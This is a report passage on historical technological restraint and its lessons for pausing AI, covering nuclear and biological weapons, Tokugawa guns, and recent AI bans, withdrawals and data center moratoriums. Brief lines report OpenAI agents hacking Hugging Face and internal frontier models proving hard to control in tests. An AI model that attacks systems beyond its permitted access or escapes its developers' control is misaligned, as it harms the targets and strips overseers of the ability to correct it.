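The number of nuclear weapons programs depends on what qualifies as one, because some governments only discussed the idea. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, lists Brazil, Italy, Japan, Romania, South Korea and Sweden among the countries that recent research shows had nuclear ambitions. He notes that historians no longer divide countries simply into nuclear and non-nuclear. Some countries, such as Japan, have no bomb but have the materials and skills to build one fairly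 quickly, so their restraint is reversible.

Countries gave up nuclear weapons programs for different reasons. Sweden began planning a bomb in the 1950s but stopped in the 1960s after a long public debate. Its leaders thought the money would be better spent on conventional forces, and they expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, and could threaten to withdraw the military protection they relied on. Taiwan tried again in secret, until one of its senior nuclear scientists passed evidence to the CIA and fled to the United States in 1988. Other programs ended by force. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

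South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had completed six bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990. The government joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and de Klerk revealed the program to parliament in March 1993. International inspectors examined the records and sites and found no sign that South Africa had kept a bomb.

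South Africa had unusual reasons for giving up its nuclear weapons. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs made the country's isolation worse. Many historians also suspect that the white government did not want to leave them to the African National Congress, which was likely to win the first free election. South Africa destroyed the weapons and most of the documents, and its bomb designers moved to other work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* treats the loss of such materials, skills and institutions as the way to make disarmament hard to reverse. But South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, reportedly about 220 kilograms in 2015, enough for several bombs.

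Giving up nuclear weapons can leave a country worse off. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union and sent them to Russia by 1996, in return for promises that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to launch the missiles, so the arsenal was not a working deterrent, but many Ukrainians now regret giving it up.

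Restraint on nuclear weapons has mostly held among countries without them. The clearest exception is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. None of the nine nuclear states has given up its arsenal, as South Africa did, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War and by the 1960s had produced several, including anthrax and a fungus that destroys rice. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them all and ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He extended the decision to toxins three months later.

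Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker describes an official review that found the weapons had limited military value because they acted slowly, depended on the weather and could harm the side that used them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that further American research would show poorer countries how to kill large numbers of people cheaply. The United States therefore lost little by stopping and stood to gain if other countries stopped too. Anger at the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam also gave Nixon a political reason to act.

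The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization set up in the early 1970s. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people and produced weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

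In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published research that traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the plant.

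The Soviet program is one of the worst known violations of an arms treaty. It lasted for almost two decades after the convention was signed, and only defectors exposed its full extent. The United States complied without obvious harm, probably because its security never depended on these weapons. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose company secrets.

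No government now admits to having biological weapons, and almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. But the US State Department said in its 2025 arms control report that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programs. Russia denies this. The norm against these weapons has survived, but nobody can confirm that every country obeys it.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

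Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths quickly copied them, and by the end of the century armies there used them in very large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan then gave them up. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns, while the samurai returned to the sword. Perrin attributed this partly to the samurai's dislike of a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained warrior. Writing during the Cold War, he hoped to show that a society could give up an advanced weapon.

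Historians of Japan have corrected much of this story, which is popular with people who study restraint and which Maas lists as a ban that lasted 250 years. The shoguns restricted guns but never banned them completely. Domains kept stocks of firearms in their castles, and samurai continued to train with them in gunnery schools. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive boar and deer away from their crops. In some domains, villagers had more guns than the samurai. Officials licensed these guns and sometimes collected them, but treated them largely as farm tools.

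Peace explains most of what Perrin observed. The Tokugawa defeated their last major rivals in 1615 and put down a large rebellion in 1637 and 1638, in which both sides used guns. After that, Japan fought no major war for more than two centuries, so its rulers had little reason to buy more guns or improve them. Their control over gunmakers also helped them stop rivals from arming, which they had good reason to do. They mainly restrained the development of new guns and the use of guns in fighting, and even that depended on having no foreign enemy nearby.

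Farmers also seem to have limited their use of guns. Peasants held thousands of protests under the Tokugawa, and although many villages had guns, protesters very rarely used them against officials. Howell's work suggests that both peasants and officials saw guns as tools for dealing with animals. This restraint was narrower than the kind Perrin described, but the evidence for it is better.

The restraint ended when a foreign threat appeared. After the American squadron arrived in 1853, the shogunate and its rivals bought modern rifles and artillery from abroad, and by the late 1860s they were using them against each other. Because of the long pause, Japan had to accept unfavorable treaties from countries with better weapons, but its people had lived through more than 200 years with very little war.

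### How many of these technologies resembled AI?

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, has uses across most of the economy. The table shows how widely used, profitable and general-purpose each of the eight technologies was when people began to restrain it.

| Technology | In wide use? | Profitable? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, but with falling margins | No, though they had several industrial uses |
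| Nuclear power | Yes | Existing plants often were, but new ones often weren't | No, it was one of several ways to make electricity |
| Supersonic airliners | No | Not yet in service, and later barely profitable even with government help | No |
| Solar geoengineering | No | No market | No |
| Human cloning and gene editing | No | No legal market | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Not sold commercially | No |
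| Biological weapons | No | Not sold commercially | No |
| Guns in Japan | Yes | Yes, for gunmakers in wartime | No |

Of the eight cases, only CFCs, nuclear power and Japanese guns were in wide use. Japan kept its guns, and nuclear power continued to grow in other countries. That leaves CFCs as the only profitable, widely used technology that almost the whole world gave up, and most of their users could switch to another chemical or process. Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison with AI, but Hatz notes that critics object to this comparison because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. None of the eight cases involves a profitable general-purpose technology that people gave up after it was in wide use.

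## What made restraint possible, and whether AI shares it

Similar conditions recur in many cases where people held a technology back. Users of CFCs could switch to other chemicals. Few countries could build nuclear weapons, and reactors are hard to hide. A country that paid for geoengineering would see most of the benefit go to others. Scientists' disapproval discouraged embryo editing, and the Chernobyl accident turned Italian voters against nuclear power.

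Some abandoned projects also had nothing to sell before they were finished. The US government spent about $1 billion over 15 years on a nuclear-powered bomber, and President Kennedy canceled it in 1961 before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power. Because the project earned no money, it depended on officials' willingness to keep funding it. Maas, who counts nuclear aircraft among his cases of restraint, thinks AI mostly lacks this weakness.

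Restraint also depends on what officials get blamed for. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone might have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. One is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using such trials against Covid-19 lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Korzekwa estimates only "many thousands of lives". Researchers ran the first Covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks ethics boards are cautious partly because people blame them if a volunteer dies, but not if others die waiting for a vaccine.

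Politicians who decide about AI may instead fear being blamed for delay. On 13 September 2026, President Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

| Condition | Evidence on AI in late 2026 | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A good substitute | Narrow or assistive AI can do some of the work, but nobody knows how much | Disputed |
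| Visible facilities | Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centers with a combined computing load of 15.1 gigawatts | Favors it |
| Few capable actors | Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI | Favors it |
| Gains that are slow or hard to capture | More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT | Opposes it |
| No profitable intermediate products | Developers sell access to each model while they work on the next | Opposes it |
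| A strong norm among scientists or the public | 1,171 employees of AI companies asked for help to make pacing possible, but their companies are still training new models | Disputed |
| A memorable accident | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but no AI accident has affected public opinion as Chernobyl did | Disputed |
| Regulators blamed for harm but not for delay | President Trump fears losing the American lead | Opposes it in the United States |

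The table can't serve as a scorecard, because researchers identified these conditions after they knew how the cases had turned out. There are also too few cases to tell how much each condition mattered.

### Few developers and visible data centers

The physical conditions favor restraint most clearly. Epoch AI finds data centers using satellite images and building permits. The largest it knows of, in Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covered 44% of the world's AI computing power in September. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since governments can demand records that outside researchers never see. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated, and the five largest owners' share was 63% in early 2024.

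But finding a data center doesn't reveal what its owner is doing inside. Korzekwa points out that an unfinished nuclear plant is easy to recognize, whereas a data center training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. He also notes that AI may leave less room for failure. Someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, so restraint that worked as well as it has for nuclear power might not be enough for AI.

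Having few parties doesn't guarantee an agreement either. The Baruch Plan failed even though it depended mainly on the United States and the Soviet Union. Hatz reviews one study that concludes rivals won't consider any plan fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The two governments did later accept intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, which Peter Barnett cites as a precedent for AI.

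Even an agreement between two countries that can inspect each other may not last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, about 0.11 in Gan's example. This learning provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can use that time to respond if it discovers that the follower is cheating.

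Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during a pause, with computing power doubling every six months. By month 24, a follower that broke the agreement could catch up in 5.7 months. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates of what China or the United States could do. They still suggest that negotiators who want a pause of several years should also limit the supply of new chips, because growing computing power shortens the warning time.

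### Public opinion and accidents

Many Americans want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Those who thought it was developing too quickly included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Most people who worry about AI's speed also have no say in how fast companies train models.

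The norms that restrained earlier technologies were stronger than those around AI. Korzekwa thinks Pfizer might not have survived if it had infected volunteers against medical ethics. No AI developer risks that by training a larger model. He also doubts scientists could make AI research taboo, as they did with geoengineering, because many people have already built careers in AI. Norms also vary between countries, so a developer could be disgraced in one and welcome in another.

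An accident could strengthen the norm. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before major incidents. The White House accord came two weeks later and set no limit on training, so it does little to contradict that view.

Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa can't tell how much such events create opposition and how much they give existing opponents a good example. The effects of these events are also hard to predict. He sees Chernobyl as a reason to design reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Legislators might similarly respond to an AI accident by banning something that had little to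 do with the cause.

### Restraint that left few traces

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been, because a technology nobody built leaves few traces. Few people who know about the hydrogen bomb have heard that the physicist Edward Teller also proposed a bomb, never built, that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The reasons for restraint are also easy to misread. Investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Someone who knew only that the sawmills were missing might conclude that nobody had wanted them.

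Suppose people adopted 80 tempting technologies and gave up 20. If historians know about all 80 but only five of the 20, they will conclude that people gave up about 6% of them, when the true figure is 20%. This bias probably exists, but another works in the opposite direction. If ten of the 20 abandoned technologies would never have worked, they weren't really tempting, and the true figure is ten out of 90, or 11%, not 20%. Maas acknowledges that it can be hard to establish why a project ended. AI Impacts has investigated three of the 14 cases on its list, which was last updated in 2023, so nobody can yet say which bias is larger.

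Undercounting also matters more for AI systems that nobody has built than for those already in use. Abandoning a product that millions of people used, such as leaded gasoline, leaves plenty of records. Maas's argument is therefore a good reason to think that governments could forgo some future kind of AI, but a weak reason to think that they could withdraw ChatGPT.

### Can anyone recognize an overwhelming advantage in advance?

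Barnett and his Mechanize cofounders think restraint fails whenever a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Besides nuclear weapons, they cite three failures. Catholic monarchs censored and licensed printers but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read encrypted messages. Encryption software still spread over the internet.

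In all three cases, governments tried to control how other people used a technology without giving it up themselves. Britain filled its own factories with the machines it wouldn't export, and the American government kept using strong encryption. These cases are better evidence that export controls don't last than that an agreement would fail if every party had to stop. Encryption is a close parallel to open-weight models, because people can copy both as files, but a poor parallel to AI chips, which have to cross borders physically.

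Nuclear weapons are the best example for Mechanize's argument, since their advantage was obvious by 1945 and the great powers built them. But most states that considered or started a nuclear weapons program abandoned it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Sweden expected American help, which was a kind of substitute, and that South Africa no longer faced a serious enemy. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on deciding afterward what counts as a substitute or an advantage. The example is much stronger evidence that somebody will build such a technology than that every country must.

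Mechanize could answer Drago's charge that its thesis is unfalsifiable, because economists can estimate in advance what it would cost to go without a technology. The National Academies forecast that phasing out CFCs would cost about $8 a year per American, which was far from overwhelming. Suppose an advantage counts as overwhelming if it would raise a country's output by at least 10% within ten years. Anthropic's forecast implies that AI will raise American productivity by 10% to 13% over a decade, while the forecasts of most private-sector economists imply 1% to 3%. AI's advantage would therefore be overwhelming on Anthropic's forecast but not on the economists'. The 10% threshold is arbitrary and ignores military uses, but anyone who sets a threshold now can check the prediction later.

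Substitutes are harder to identify in advance because restraint can create them. DuPont's replacements for CFCs became worth selling only once governments restricted the originals. Someone applying Mechanize's rule in 1982 might have concluded that refrigerators had no affordable alternative to CFCs. Drago suggests powerful narrow systems as a substitute for general-purpose AI, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. These systems might provide much of the scientific benefit, but a protein model can't do office work.

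Korzekwa's biggest doubt about AI Impacts' cases partly supports Mechanize. He can't tell whether the people who showed restraint gave up something closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it is unclear who could have captured the value. An earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives without necessarily earning Pfizer much more, and a utility can't charge people for the cleaner air that a nuclear plant provides. But he notes that drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so they would have gained something from faster ones.

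He expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and ChatGPT's paying customers suggest he was right. In 2023 he also compared the trillions at stake in his cases with AI funding of roughly $100 billion a year. Just five technology companies are on course to make nearly nine times that in capital investments in 2026. Some of that spending isn't for AI, but the comparison is still much less reassuring than it was.

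### Does limiting deployment slow development?

Korzekwa draws another lesson from AI Impacts' cases, which is that limiting the use of a technology can also slow its improvement. Manufacturers often find ways to cut costs as they produce more. If the first unit costs C₁, the cost after x units is roughly

C₁ × x^(−b),

where a larger b means faster learning. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. After ten doublings the technology costs 11% of its original price, but if a government stops production after four, it still costs 41%. Korzekwa thinks American nuclear power lost much of this learning, so its plants stayed expensive, which gave utilities another reason not to build them. Nuclear costs also rose for other reasons, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

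Korzekwa is very unsure whether the same would happen with AI. Developers might be able to build dangerous systems with little deployment, and it is hard to say where testing ends and deployment begins. If a government allowed only safe products, developers could also use what they learned from those products to build dangerous ones.

A ban on sales might even speed up research at first, because it would free the chips that serve customers. In Gan's model, a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and research speed grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. If the developer moved the customers' share to capability research, that research would go about 1.4 times as fast (√(0.95/0.50)).

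But the developer would also lose income that helps pay for new chips. If its computing power stayed constant instead of doubling every six months, the developer would be ahead of where it would otherwise have been for about the first ten months, and increasingly behind after that. A short ban could therefore speed up development, while a long one would slow it unless investors or a government replaced the lost income. The developer couldn't move every chip to research at once, so the early gain would probably be smaller.

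Developers also learn by using AI themselves. Peter Barnett warns that running a model able to automate AI research could produce rapid progress, even without another large training run. A ban on sales wouldn't prevent this, because developers could run the model without customers. A ban aimed only at frontier developers wouldn't remove most of the demand for chips, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Chipmakers could therefore keep making chips cheaper.

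Limits on deployment would have a more direct effect on how well people learn to use AI. A hospital that adopts it discovers problems that its supplier can fix for the next hospital, and a ban would stop that learning. If governments restricted only the systems that replace workers, systems that assist workers would gain customers and probably improve faster. Drago fears that companies will automate jobs first, leaving the people who would have bought assistive AI unable to afford it. Assistive AI could then become like nuclear power, which was once feasible but became too expensive to compete.

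## AI deployments that have been stopped, withdrawn or refused

Governments, companies and communities have ended or limited some uses of AI. These cases are more direct evidence about AI than the history of refrigerants or reactors, although most are small and several lasted only weeks.

### Why organizations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, collected cases of abandoned AI systems from two sources. The first was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the recorded responses of the organizations involved for words such as "suspension", "withdrawal" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They removed 52 because no AI system was involved, or because the organization had only changed its system or later brought it back. That left 91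 cases from 2016 to 2025.

Organizations had deployed 85% of these systems before giving them up. Many of the 91 decisions had several causes. Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, contributed to 81 decisions, criticism from the public or experts to 48, legal concerns to 38, and poor performance to 23. The paper's summary table gives slightly different counts, including 37 for legal concerns.

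The second source was a survey of people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 systems that an organization had abandoned and five that an organization kept developing although the respondent thought it should have stopped. Respondents gave technical difficulties, such as poor data, as a reason to stop 14 of these 17 systems, and a lack of money, staff or other resources as a reason to stop nine. Ethical concerns came up three times and legal concerns once. Eleven of the 12 abandoned systems were stopped before deployment.

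The two sets of causes differ largely because the cases came from different sources. A database of controversies contains systems that upset people, while engineers also remember projects that never worked.

Neither source can show how often organizations abandon AI. The 91 cases that ended in abandonment are about 4% of the incidents in the database, not 4% of all AI systems. The database also leaves out cases where a firm quietly drops a disappointing chatbot without any incident. By contrast, in a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of the North American and European companies surveyed had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17% a year earlier. Many of those projects were experiments, and a company can cancel most of its experiments while using AI more each year.

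Chappidi and Singh also excluded systems that came back, which removed most of the evidence on how long a withdrawal lasts. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed testing in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept selling the rest. Malta stopped a video surveillance program and, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it. Chappidi and Singh consider such returns likely. Several survey respondents said their organizations might revive a project if they had more time or staff, and three said it had been cheaper or easier to have someone else build the system.

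### Bans and suspensions by governments

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting Italians' personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy, though programmers there could still use other AI tools. It restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for people who did not want their data used for training. OpenAI made some of these changes available outside Italy too.

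Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data in January 2025, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Italians could still run the models on their own computers or use them through another company.

Limits on facial recognition have lasted longer, but governments have weakened some of them. San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using the technology in May 2019, and more than a dozen American cities adopted similar rules. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, after murders rose, the city let police use it again to investigate violent crimes. In 2021 Virginia stopped most local police from using it, then allowed it again a year later with rules on accuracy.

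Some police officers also found ways around the limits. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches that their own departments were not allowed to run. In 2025 it reported that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending officers live alerts for about two years, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The bans probably still reduced use, since asking another force takes time and leaves a record, but nobody has counted the searches that police would otherwise have made.

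The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, is too recent to judge. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use AI in the EU to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Image generators with adequate safeguards against such use remain legal (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

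Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began, according to Mantzarlis (2026), *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude for free. Because the law protects real people, this test doesn't prove that the sites broke it, but it gives little reason to think they would refuse a photograph of a real person.

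At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labeled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If regulators closed those sites, the owners could run the same model under a new name. Regulators may have more success with the large companies that lead users to the apps. The European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to stop the apps from spreading through their services.

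On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order, which covers only freeways, came after three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November and another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the order has no end date and will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

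Waymo then suspended customer rides on freeways in every city that had them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), but kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Aguilar Prieto notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

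This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the first began in May, after cars drove into closed construction zones, and that service was returning by late July. The same fault reappeared about three months later, which suggests that the company or the regulator considered it fixed too soon.

The ban may also cause more injuries by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. Waymo calculates that its cars have been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the figure mainly describes city streets and may not hold on freeways. It also does not measure the danger to road workers.

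A company can abandon an AI product after a suspension while a competitor continues to offer the same service. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise then stopped operating driverless cars nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Waymo was expanding in the meantime, so people in San Francisco could still take a driverless taxi.

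### Companies that gave work back to people

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a company changing its mind about replacing staff with AI, but it also increased its use of AI. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to one. In November 2025 Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

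Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because an AI voice system was answering calls. The employees' union disputed that the system had reduced the workload, and in August the bank apologized and reversed the cuts. The bank continued to pursue AI, announcing a partnership with OpenAI that same month.

In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial in which IBM software had taken orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs, and staff took over again. This full return to the old method was easy because the restaurants still had people who knew how to take an order. The company said it still expected to use voice ordering in the future.

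Companies have also withdrawn features that worked. In November 2021 Facebook stopped recognizing faces in users' photos and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Its owner, Meta, began testing facial recognition again in October 2024 to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, though teenagers could still use other companies' chatbots.

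### Models that laboratories withheld or delayed

OpenAI refused to publish the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, fearing that people would use it to produce false news. By August two researchers had trained their own version, and in November OpenAI published the full model, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay gave researchers some time to study the risks but did not prevent wider use.

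A model may stay available after its developer takes down the public demonstration. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta closed its demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. The weights stayed available. In 2023 Stanford University took down its demonstration of a small model called Alpaca but left the code and training data online. Chappidi and Singh use the Alpaca case to show that cost can matter even when critics have raised ethical concerns, since a Stanford spokesperson cited the expense of running the demonstration.

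Developers may now be holding back much more powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on interviews with more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described these models as difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

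OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited its delay in training a recent model. But Mills's sources are anonymous and some work outside the two companies, so the report is not evidence of what share of employees hold these views. It also doesn't name a model that either company has decided to withhold permanently.

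A company can still use a model that it keeps internal. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and unreleased OpenAI models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. If a company sells only weaker models and keeps its best one for research, that model may still help to build its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Of the options that employees are debating, only a halt to training would stop companies from creating stronger models.

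### Communities that refuse data centers

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers in July 2026. The order pauses environmental permits (Law360, *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*) for new projects that would use at least 50 megawatts (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). It lasts up to a year and is meant to protect the environment and the electricity grid (ABC News, 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*).

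New York's statewide moratorium on data centers halts $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is a large sum for one state, but only about 1% of what analysts expect the five biggest technology companies to invest in 2026. Existing data centers can keep running.

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, although governors and legislators in other states hesitated to copy New York. In one week of September, eight more places approved moratoriums and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban, according to *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (Strisker, 2026), a newsletter on local regulation.

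Most of the data center pauses are short. Pima County, Arizona, narrowly approved a 120-day pause because of public health concerns and a revision of its zoning rules (Cree 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*). Durham County, North Carolina, approved a nine-month pause, matching one in the city of Durham (Michaels and Chen 2026, *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*). Commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, voted unanimously for a one-year pause, during which officials will draft regulations (Dorsainvil 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). A county that is writing rules for data centers probably expects to allow some.

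Short pauses can grow longer, however. Baltimore County extended its moratorium by a year in September (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). On 1 December, Bulloch County in Georgia added six months to its own (Statesboro Herald, *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months*). A developer who can't tell when a pause will end may give up on the county.

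Developers that give up on building a data center in one county usually look for another. Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for a different site in the region. Singapore stopped approving most new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Developers built many just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where they could serve the same customers.

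A moratorium on new data centers also doesn't shrink existing ones. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin in about 2021, yet data centers' share of the country's electricity use rose from 14% that year to 22% in 2024, because existing centers were expanding and others already had contracts. At the end of 2025, Ireland's regulator decided to allow new connections if data centers provide enough generating capacity to match their demand.

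Local refusals already delay developers, and they could still slow AI's growth if suitable land and electricity became scarce everywhere. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents helped block between May 2024 and March 2025, and $46 billion that they helped delay. It didn't establish how many of the blocked projects later went ahead elsewhere.

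### Bans in schools and workplaces

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, mainly over concerns about cheating and accuracy. They lifted the ban in May, and the schools' chancellor, David Banks, said their first reaction had overlooked the technology's potential. Students could still use ChatGPT at home during the ban, so it may have shifted more use to home than it prevented.

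Workplace bans have often ended when the employer found a version of AI it trusted. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in early 2023, and by the following year was giving tens of thousands of employees its own assistant, which relied partly on OpenAI's models. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in May 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, then introduced its own model that November. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024, but announced in September 2025 that it would offer them the tool.

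These employers objected to sending confidential information to an outside company, and suppliers could solve that problem by changing their contracts and storing data separately. An objection to the use itself, such as a teacher's belief that students should write their own essays, is harder for a supplier to remove. Bans based on such objections may last longer, but they are harder to enforce when everyone has the tool at home.

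### Public opinion and official decisions

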